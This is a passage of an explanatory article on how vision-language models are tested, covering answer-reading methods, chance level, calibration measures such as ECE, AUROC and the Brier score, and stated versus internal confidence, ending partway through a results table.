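# Evaluating calibration, in-context learning and robustness in vision-language models

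## Vision-language models and how a test of one is built

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Many researchers call these systems multimodal large language models. People use them to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and medical scans, search documents and, increasingly, operate software and robots. The standard measure of their performance is accuracy. A tester asks the model a few thousand questions about images and counts the right answers.

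Two models that each answer 80% of the questions correctly may still differ in how much confidence they assign to their wrong answers, or in how well they answer questions about a blurred photograph. *ChEF* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring six properties alongside accuracy: calibration, in-context learning, instruction following, language performance, hallucination and robustness. Scores on these properties are easier to interpret if you know what the model computes and how a tester gets an answer from it.

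### From an image to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers (a vector). To process a picture, a vision-language model must first convert it into vectors too. Vo (2026) describes the usual method in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models. A visual encoder cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels. It flattens each patch into a row of numbers, multiplies the row by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds information about the patch's position in the image. Several layers of processing then update each patch's vector with information from all the others. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens.

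These vectors are rarely the size the language model takes as input, so another learned layer converts them. In many designs, the picture and the question then form one sequence. Other designs add layers to the language model that let its text tokens use information from the visual ones.

Smaller patches keep more detail, but they produce more visual tokens, which requires more computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 tokens with patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 784 with patches of 8 by 8.

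From here on the model does what any language model does: it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$, written in response to an image with visual tokens $V$, it is

$$p(abc \mid V) = p(a \mid V) \times p(b \mid V, a) \times p(c \mid V, a, b)$$

Each factor comes from the same calculation. The model boils everything so far down to one vector $h$, compares it with a learned vector $E_w$ for each token $w$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

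$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(E_w^{\top} h)}{\sum_{u} \exp(E_u^{\top} h)}$$

To write text, the system picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. If it always picks the most probable token, the same input should give the same output, and testers often choose that setting. A tester can examine both the text and the token probabilities, which do not always agree.

### The parts of a test

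Every test needs data, a prompt, a way of reading the answer and a way of scoring it. Shi and colleagues call these the Scenario, the Instruction, the Inferencer and the Metric, and they call a combination of the four a Recipe. Their software, ChEF (Comprehensive Evaluation Framework), lets users combine different versions of each part.

One of their recipes tests captioning on Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. The prompt asks for a caption and includes a few solved examples. The software then computes the probability the model assigns to each of four candidate captions, one right and three wrong but similarly worded, and counts how often the right one gets the highest probability, so the model never has to write a caption. Another recipe tests object detection. Its prompt first asks what is in the image, then offers candidate boxes around the object, which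 the software made by shifting and resizing the true box. A good score shows that a model can recognise the right box among several, which is much easier than drawing one.

So the way of reading the answer can change what a test measures, even when the data stay the same.

### Three ways to read one answer

An example test item consists of a photograph of a house, the question "What colour is the front door?" and the options (A) red, (B) green, (C) blue and (D) white. The door is blue, so the correct answer is (C).

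The most natural method is to let the model write its answer freely. The reply might be "C", "The door looks blue to me", or two paragraphs of text, and the tester has to turn it into a letter. *LEMON* (2026), a test on instructional videos, first applies fixed rules, which recognise forms such as "(A)" or "Answer is" but not a reply that opens with "I think". It passes the replies that these rules miss to a second language model, GPT-4o, which infers the most probable choice. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) is stricter, since its extracting model may only recover an answer that the reply already contains, and refusals and unreadable replies count as wrong. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a project on training data for language models, uses a similar extractor and also reports the share of replies that contain one clear choice. The stricter approach seems right, because an extractor that guesses may record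 an answer the model never gave.

Extracting a model's choice from its reply used to be a serious obstacle. When Shi and colleagues applied the first-pass extraction step of MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning, it recovered a choice from 91.52% of InstructBLIP's replies but only 14.78% of LLaVA's. The problem has since shrunk, at least for prompts that ask for a letter. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) compared automatic extraction with a human reading for two newer models, and the two methods agreed more than 99% of the time.

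In likelihood scoring, the tester ends the prompt with "Answer:" and compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters as the next token, so no answer has to be extracted from generated text. Suppose the model gives 0.02 to A, 0.03 to B, 0.12 to C and 0.03 to D, and spreads the other 0.80 over tokens such as "The". C has the highest probability of the four letters, so it is taken as the model's answer. Dividing its 0.12 by the four letters' total of 0.20 gives 0.60, which can serve as the model's confidence in that answer. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of knowledge about Arabic and Islamic culture, follows this procedure.

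There are variants. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) distinguishes scoring the letter, scoring the text of each option while the prompt lists all of them, and scoring each option's text without showing the others. Option texts bring in a complication, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one and so long options tend to lose. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the $k$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_k$ of an option:

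$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(w_j \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})$$

Likelihood scoring always yields an answer, but it may not be the answer the model would have written. *You May Speak Freely* (2025) cites several studies of text-only models in which the first-token probabilities often did not match the written reply.

The third method combines the other two. The tester asks the model to think step by step and lets it write its reasoning, such as a remark that the door matches the blue window frames. The tester then compares the probabilities of the four letters. ChEF uses this method on MMBench and on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

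Whether the tester compares the answer letters before or after the model reasons can change the score a great deal. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models* (Li, Qiu and Xu, 2026) examines a shortcut in which the tester adds "Let me think step by step." but compares the letters before the model has written anything. On ScienceQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.76% with ordinary likelihood scoring and 45.48% with the shortcut. The model could still answer most of the questions after the cue, scoring 75.24% when it wrote out its reasoning and the final choice was extracted from the text. Replies with no recoverable choice account for up to five points of the remaining gap. On one typical question, the model gave 0.904 to the correct option C without the cue and 0.980 to option A with it. The cue invites prose, and on the questions with images the letters together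 held only about 1.5 billionths of the total probability after it, so the tester was comparing very small probabilities. The effect varies by test, and the same model lost 54 points on a test of diagrams but gained almost six on MMBench.

Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench*, gave several models the same four-option questions and scored the answers both as written and by likelihood. In English, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.883 on its written answers and 0.336 by likelihood, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Gemma 4 31B fell from 0.898 to 0.430, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only from 0.869 to 0.654. The researchers take the low figures as a sign of weaker underlying reasoning, and argue that a scoring artefact would not affect some models so much more than others. But a model that writes the right answer 88% of the time presumably knows most of those answers,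 and the results of Li and colleagues weaken the argument about artefacts. They traced their own drop to how the answers were read, yet it still varied widely between models, from 54 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the diagram test to 32 for the smaller Qwen model.

Testers often can't choose how to score a model. Likelihood scoring needs the model's probabilities, and companies that sell access to a closed model may not reveal them. Abootorabi and colleagues had to leave the likelihood column blank for GPT-4o mini. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, scores open models by likelihood and closed ones by their written answers, so comparisons between the two groups are unreliable. Without the probabilities, testers also can't compute any measure of confidence that depends on them. Shi and colleagues skipped calibration for this reason when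 they tried a small version of their tests on OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Bard.

### ChEF's six properties

ChEF appeared in November 2023. Its one-line questions for the six properties, lightly reworded, are these:

- Calibration: is the model's expressed certainty accurate?
- In-context learning: does it learn from the solved examples in its prompt?
- Instruction following: does it do as the instructions tell it?
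- Language performance: is its description of what it sees readable?
- Hallucination: does it avoid mentioning objects that the image does not contain?
- Robustness: does it withstand damage to the image or the text?

Shi and colleagues say a model needs these to be a reliable agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps.

Much of the approach comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, an earlier project for text-only models. HELM set out to measure accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on each of 16 core scenarios. It called its metrics "desiderata", the word Shi and colleagues use for their six properties. A run in HELM consists of a scenario, a model with a procedure for adapting it to the task, and one or more metrics. ChEF in effect splits the second of these into the prompt and the method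 for reading the answer. It kept calibration and robustness from HELM's list but left out the social measures, and Shi and colleagues named safety and bias as gaps.

HELM's own extension to images, *VHELM* (2024), made nearly the opposite choice. Its nine aspects include bias, fairness, toxicity and safety, but not calibration. It scores multiple-choice answers by matching the model's text against the correct option, which gives no measure of the model's confidence. There is no agreed list of qualities a good vision-language model should have, and ChEF's six are one reasonable selection.

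The original study's definitions and formulas remain more useful than its scores, because the models it tested are now of historical interest. The nine models were LLaVA, LAMM, MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2, InstructBLIP, Shikra and Kosmos-2, and they had between 1.6 and 13 billion parameters. The best of them reached 55.18% on ScienceQA.

### Does the prompt's wording change the score?

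Shi and colleagues preferred likelihood scoring partly because it seemed less sensitive to prompt wording. They tested three models with differently worded prompts on two datasets, ScienceQA and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. On CIFAR-10, accuracy measured from free-text answers varied widely with the wording, while accuracy under likelihood scoring was higher and varied much less. On ScienceQA, asking for reasoning raised accuracy slightly but did not make it more stable. Written reasoning followed by likelihood scoring gave the best mix of accuracy and stability, and became the default for that dataset.

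Later work on text-only models found the reverse. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried twelve prompt templates on a set of science questions. Under likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

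The two results conflict less than they seem to. The free-text methods that Shi and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 matched words, at best allowing for synonyms, and their models often wrote replies that no simple rule could parse. Hua and colleagues had newer models and a judge that could recognise a right answer in any phrasing. The 2023 finding probably reflects the limits of crude answer-matching, and it gives little reason to prefer likelihood scoring today.

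Some of the sensitivity comes from the models themselves. Ismithdeen and colleagues tried 61 kinds of prompt on ten vision-language models and saw accuracy shift by up to 15%, even though they extracted the models' answers almost perfectly. A few of those prompts, such as one telling the model to act as a careless student, arguably set a different task. But even with the most extreme results removed, the smallest model, InternVL2.5-1B, averaged 43.6% on one test across the full set of prompts, compared with 50.0% with the plainest prompt.

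### Chance level

Chance level is the accuracy that random guessing would reach. If question $i$ offers $m_i$ options and a test has $N$ questions, it is

$$\text{chance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i}$$

Chance level is 25% when every question has four options. Shi and colleagues put it at 27.57% for MMBench and 35.80% for ScienceQA, where many questions have only two or three options. The figure depends on which questions are included. In the full ScienceQA test split that Li and colleagues used, 52.5% of questions have two options, and chance level is 40.0%.

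Raw scores can mislead when they are not compared with chance. In ChEF, LLaVA scored higher on ScienceQA (46.55%) than on MMBench (43.13%), but it beat chance by more on MMBench (15.56 points, compared with 10.75 on ScienceQA). The 45.48% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored with the reasoning shortcut is also very weak evidence of ability. When Li and colleagues shuffled the options, the model chose the first one 93.54% of the time, and its accuracy was only 5.8 points higher than it would have been if it had always chosen the first.

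A score near chance also does not show why a model failed. Kosmos-2 scored 34.60% on ScienceQA, just below guessing, and 32.82% on MMBench. Yet it identified 88.87% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing would earn 10%, so it could evidently recognise what was in an image. Shi and colleagues concluded that it could not connect the letters A to D with the answers they stood for. MMBench has a stricter setting that rotates the options and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Guessing among four options would earn credit on about 0.4% of questions. In this setting, Kosmos-2 fell to 1.2% and LLaVA fell from 43.13% to 10.24%.

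## Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To put this formally, let $c$ be the model's confidence in an answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every confidence } p \text{ that the model gives}$$

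The confidence may be a number the model outputs when prompted for it, or one the tester computes from the model's token probabilities. Calibration is defined the same way in both cases.

A well-calibrated model need not be accurate. A program that picks at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated but right only a quarter of the time. Calibration also doesn't guarantee discrimination, which means giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A hospital that sends a model's least confident readings of scans to a radiologist needs discrimination, so that the misread scans are among those it sends. It also needs calibration if it wants to estimate how many mistakes remain among the scans nobody rechecks.

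### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A model may give a confidence of exactly 0.813 only once, so a tester can't check calibration one confidence value at a time. Testers usually sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, then compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, points below it overconfidence and points above it underconfidence.

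Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, in which each bin counts in proportion to its number of answers. *MSQA* (2026), a question-answering test that covers many languages and cultures, uses the standard formula with ten bins of equal width:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

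Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_k$ is the set of answers in bin $k$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the accuracy and mean confidence for that bin.

Take 100 answers that fall into two bins. The first holds 60 answers with a mean confidence of 0.90, of which 45 are right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and its gap 0.15. The second holds 40 answers with a mean confidence of 0.60, of which 26 are right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and its gap 0.05. Then

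$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but taking the absolute value of each gap hides this difference. Some testers prefer the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so that large gaps count for more. In this example it is 0.12. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15.

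### AUROC and the Brier score

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0, because all its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy. But its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to doubt.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures what is missing. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones,

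$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

The model that always gives 0.90 assigns the same confidence to both answers in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for confidences drawn at random. By contrast, a model that is right 90% of the time and gives 0.65 to every right answer and 0.55 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1 but a very high ECE of 0.37. The earlier example has an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance, if all the answers within each bin have the same confidence.

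Real models come close to the constant case. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) measured the confidence Qwen3-VL-4B reported on CLEVR, a test about pictures of simple geometric objects. The model was right 92.0% of the time, with an excellent ECE of 0.025 but an AUROC of only 0.517. Training it to report better confidences raised its AUROC to 0.797 but also raised its ECE slightly, to 0.035, so someone looking only at ECE would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

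AUROC needs a fair number of wrong answers to be reliable. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 clear photographs of food. AUROC was 0.49 for the model's stated confidence and 0.92 for its token probabilities, although their reliability diagrams looked the same. But only one of the 100 answers was wrong, so both figures depend on how its confidence ranked against that of the other 99.

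The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The model that always gives 0.90 scores 0.09. In the two-bin example, again with equal confidences within each bin, the score is 0.218, and it splits neatly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.6 \times 0.15^2 + 0.4 \times 0.05^2}_{\text{miscalibration: } 0.0145} + \underbrace{0.6 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.35}_{\text{remaining uncertainty: } 0.2035}$$

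Correcting the confidence values would remove only the first part, which is small. The second part shrinks when a model makes fewer mistakes or separates its right answers from its wrong ones more cleanly.

Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, because a model can't improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence. If the true chance of being right is $p$, reporting $c$ has an expected cost of

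$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $c = p$. This makes the score suitable for training. The basic reward that Xiao and colleagues build on gives one point for a right answer and subtracts $(c-y)^2$.

### Why one model can have many ECEs

The choice of bins can change the ECE considerably. If a tester puts all 100 answers from the example into a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.71, so the ECE drops from 0.11 to 0.07. It drops because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. On the same data, splitting a bin can raise the ECE but never lower it.

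Very small bins have the opposite problem, since accuracy within them is partly luck. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, ten in each of ten equal-width bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.10. With 100 answers in each bin, the ECE would still be about 0.03. Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA*, which presents a test of visual knowledge, guards against this in its reliability diagram by plotting only bins with more than 20 answers.

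Equal-width bins also work poorly for current models, because so many of their confidences are close to 1. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), all 2,000 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell into the top bin of ten. The adaptive calibration error instead uses bins that each hold the same number of answers.

The multiple-choice format also affects calibration results. If the tester rescales the probabilities of four letters to sum to one, the chosen letter always has a confidence of at least 0.25, and a model that performs at chance can be well calibrated by giving each letter equal probability. Rescaling can also make a model appear far more confident in the same answer. In the earlier example of the blue door, it raised the probability of the letter C from 0.12 to 0.60.

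The difficulty of the test can affect expected calibration error (ECE) more than any of these factors. On VQAv2, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mean confidence of 0.999 but was right only 55.6% of the time, and its ECE was 0.443. On a test using photographs from the COCO collection, its confidences again all fell in the top bin, but it was right 91.1% of the time and its ECE was 0.087. The ECE was lower because the model got more answers right, not because it had become better at judging them. The much smaller SmolVLM2-500M showed the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 0.228 on VQAv2 and 0.431 on the COCO test, where it was right 92.2% of the time but mostly gave confidences between 0.37 and 0.63.

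In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) compared eight models on picture-matching tasks and found a rank correlation of −0.96 between ECE and accuracy. They concluded that ECE added little as a separate measure. The same pattern appears across text tests. GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 34.1% on MSQA, which the test's creators considered reasonable compared with the other models. Its average error was 12% on the logical proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), where 12 to 13% counted as respectable. There is no agreed pass mark for ECE, and it is hard to interpret without the accuracy next to it.

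Breaking an ECE down by group can help if the tester chooses the groups sensibly. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B had an overall ECE of 0.172 on yes-or-no questions about what two speakers both know. The figure was 0.057 where the correct answer was yes and 0.484 where it was no. Part of this gap comes from grouping the questions by their correct answer. A model that always answers yes with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated on a test where 80% of the correct answers are yes, but grouping the questions this way gives an ECE of 0.20 for the yes group and 0.80 for the no group. Grouping by the model's own answer or by the type of question avoids this problem.

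### Temperature scaling

If a model is consistently too confident or not confident enough, a simple correction may be all it needs. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores $z_i$ behind the probabilities by a constant $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution and a value below 1 sharpens it. In the door example, the four letters had rescaled probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.15. With $T = 2$ the confidence in C falls from 0.60 to 0.42, and with $T = 0.5$ it rises to 0.87. C remains the most probable answer in both cases, so accuracy doesn't change. The tester chooses the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit the outcomes on a separate set of questions with known answers, then keeps it fixed.

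The method works only as long as the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same. Ferdous chose $T = 0.5$ on clear photographs, where the model was right 99% of the time but somewhat underconfident, and the ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002. On very dark versions of the photographs, where accuracy collapsed, the same correction raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. At $T = 0.5$, a confidence of 0.90 becomes about 0.99, which matches the model's accuracy on the clear photographs but is even further above its accuracy on the dark ones.

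No single temperature can calibrate Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both VQAv2 and COCO. It would turn a confidence of 0.999 into the same value on both tests, but that value would have to be about 0.56 on one and 0.91 on the other to match accuracy. Temperature scaling also can't make confidence distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when it hardly varies between answers.

Training can do more. Averaged over 13 tests, Xiao and colleagues cut the ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763. Accuracy also rose, from 51.6% to 72.7%, which by itself would lower an overconfident model's ECE, so the AUROC is better evidence that the confidences improved. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), which tested this method and two others, found that training made the stated confidence depend more on the model's own reasoning but still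 not fully reflect it.

### Selective answering and the risk-coverage curve

One practical use of confidence is to let a model answer only when it is sure enough, and hand the remaining questions to a person. The user picks a threshold $t$ and accepts answers with confidence of at least $t$. Coverage is the share of questions the model still answers, and risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t], \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]}$$

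A risk-coverage curve shows the tradeoff between a model's error rate (risk) and the share of its answers that are included (coverage). *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) sorts a model's answers from most to least confident and records the error rate so far at each step down the list. If the confidence scores are useful, the curve starts low and rises only as less confident answers are included. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, and smaller is better.

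In the two-bin example, the model makes 29 errors in 100 answers. Accepting only the 60 high-confidence answers lowers the risk from 29% to 25%, a small improvement for giving up 40% of the questions. A threshold can't separate the answers of the model that always gives 0.90, since it accepts either all of them or none.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so a correction that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Calibration matters when the user has to choose a threshold without knowing the right answers. Someone who can tolerate one error in ten on borderline cases can rely on $t = 0.90$ only if the model is well calibrated.

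Models may also decline to answer on their own. In *WorldVQA*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked models to name things in pictures, such as a species or a landmark, and recorded how often they declined. GPT-5.1 declined 16.3% of the questions and got 29.3% of the rest right. It was wrong on about seven in ten of the questions it attempted, which does not fit Zhou and colleagues' description of a conservative strategy of answering only when certain. GPT-5.2 declined only 5.4% and was about as accurate on the rest, at 29.5%.

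### ChEF's results from 2023

For their calibration recipe, Shi and colleagues computed ECE on MMBench and ScienceQA from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters after writing its reasoning. On ScienceQA, LLaVA had an accuracy of 46.55% and an ECE of 7.26%. Otter was a little more accurate, at 50.22%, but its ECE was almost three times as high, at 21.10%.

Shi and colleagues concluded that most of the nine models were well calibrated. They attributed this mainly to the models' low confidence happening to match their low accuracy. This explanation fits LLaVA. ECE can never be smaller than the difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence, so LLaVA's mean confidence must have been low, between 39% and 54%, like its accuracy. Otter was poorly calibrated despite its low accuracy, and the same reasoning places its mean confidence only between 29% and 71%.

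But this explanation undermines the conclusion, because a program that guessed on ScienceQA and spread its probability evenly over the options would have an expected gap of zero. ChEF turns ECE into a score by subtracting it from 100%, so LLaVA gets 92.7 and Otter 78.9 there, while the guessing program would get close to 100. A model that was right half the time and always 100% confident would still get 50. Unlike ChEF's scores for in-context learning and robustness, its calibration score doesn't account for chance level. The 2023 figures show that these models were not greatly overconfident, but not how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC would measure that, but the recipe doesn't include it.

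Asking models to reason in writing before answering probably affected the numbers as well. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that in newer models this usually makes confidence from token probabilities less well calibrated. InternVL3-9B's ECE on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, rose from 0.047 to 0.200.

Greater accuracy alone has not fixed calibration in later models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found overconfidence on questions about medical images in every model family it tested. Larger models generally answered more questions correctly, but their ECE and AUROC did not improve correspondingly.

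### The leading models of 2026

The most widely reported calibration figures for leading models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the testers ask each model for an answer and its confidence, have a second model mark the answer, and calculate an RMS calibration error from the stated confidences and the marks. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's figures for May 2026. The last column below is 100 minus the accuracy, which is roughly the calibration error a model would have if it always claimed complete certainty.

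| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 55.7 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 63.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 75.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the five models, but its calibration error was close to that of a model that always reports full confidence. GPT-5.4 Pro was about as accurate and noticeably better calibrated. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard has since gained an entry with 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of only 20%, so a model can be much better calibrated than Gemini 3.1 Pro without being more accurate. In August 2025, the top entry had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. The top entry now has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39%, so accuracy has improved far more than calibration.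 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than those in the table.

These figures mostly describe how the models handle text, since only 14% of the questions require an image. The way questions were selected also inflates the calibration error. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance on it if it was multiple-choice. This removed questions that those models answered confidently and correctly but kept ones they answered confidently and wrongly, so even a well-calibrated model would look overconfident on the rest. The effect should be weaker for later models, though they presumably make some of the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key also inflate the calibration error. According to an earlier version of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in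 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's creators have since revised it.

A model's calibration can depend heavily on the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 46% on Humanity's Last Exam with an accuracy of 34%, which implies heavy overconfidence. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small private set of text-only multiple-choice questions, it had the best Brier score of the models shown, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question.

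Models are usually overconfident on tests made up entirely of image questions, too. Kimi reports severe overconfidence on the 3,500 questions of WorldVQA, where the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 47.4% right, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. The selection of questions again made the test harder. Zhou and colleagues discarded every question that all five of their screening models answered correctly, and removed some of the other easy ones.

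Wang and Rambow showed each model a grid of 12 to 18 similar pictures, such as baskets or abstract shapes, and had it find the one that a partner described, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 with each choice. In one version of the task the model got a full description, and in others it got a vague one or none and had to ask questions. The eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to report less confidence when they had less information, but their confidence was still too high for their accuracy. Most points in the reliability diagrams lay below the diagonal, where confidence exceeds accuracy, and the gap was widest with a vague description or none. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 87.5% when it chose from a full description without asking questions, but 56.7% when it started with no description. Models very rarely changed an answer. GPT-5.4 did so six times, and none of the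 changes led to the right picture, but its confidence rose by 11 points on average.

Some figures for newer models come from a test in which agents answered questions without images. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90–100 for almost all its answers, averaging about 98, and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that range when the evidence was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when it was buried. With buried evidence, models from six laboratories stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers and below 50 for only 9%.

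## Stated confidence and internal confidence

Most calibration figures for leading models use stated confidence. A tester who can see the token probabilities can compute an internal confidence instead, and anyone can ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give very different values for the same answer, and they require different amounts of computation and access to the model.

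### Where a confidence value comes from

A tester can ask any model to state its confidence by adding a line to the prompt, such as a request to rate the answer from 0 to 100. This uses only a few extra tokens, but the model may ignore the request. Ferdous tried three prompts on SmolVLM-Instruct, a small open model, with five images each, and only one of the 15 replies contained a usable number. The wording of the request can also affect the stated value. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares requests that use different scales, or the word "certainty" instead of "confidence", and reports that larger language models give more consistent values across them.

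Internal confidence requires the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model has these, and some companies supply them for closed ones. Dang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, used them for GPT-4o as well as for open models. They add almost nothing to the cost, because the model computes them anyway when it writes. For a multiple-choice question, the tester can take the rescaled probability of the chosen letter, as in the example of the blue door. For a longer answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, Ferdous takes the mean:

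$$c_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The mean of the token probabilities can be high even when the model is unsure. Suppose the name of a dish takes four tokens. The model gives the first one a probability of 0.5 and the others 1.0, since the rest of the name follows from its beginning. The mean is 0.875, but the model gives the whole name a probability of only 0.5.

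Token probabilities also provide more information about a stated confidence than the written number alone. A model that writes "9" on a scale of 0 to 10 may have given 9 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, for an average of 7.4. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes this kind of average from the ten digits.

Agreement among repeated samples needs no access to the model's internals. The tester lets the system pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so that the answers can vary, and computes

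$$c_{\text{agree}} = \frac{\text{number of samples with the most common answer}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

If seven of ten samples say "blue", the confidence in "blue" is 0.7. But drawing ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as drawing one. Free-text answers take even more, because another model may have to decide which of them mean the same thing. Measuring agreement also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

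None of these methods is always best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier studies of language models reached conflicting conclusions, and that which method looks better can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answers. Dang and colleagues compared stated and internal confidence on six multiple-choice tests with images. The table shows the AUROC for four open models on MMBench and on MMMU-Pro, a much harder test of academic subjects.

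| Model | MMBench, internal | MMBench, stated | MMMU-Pro, internal | MMMU-Pro, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
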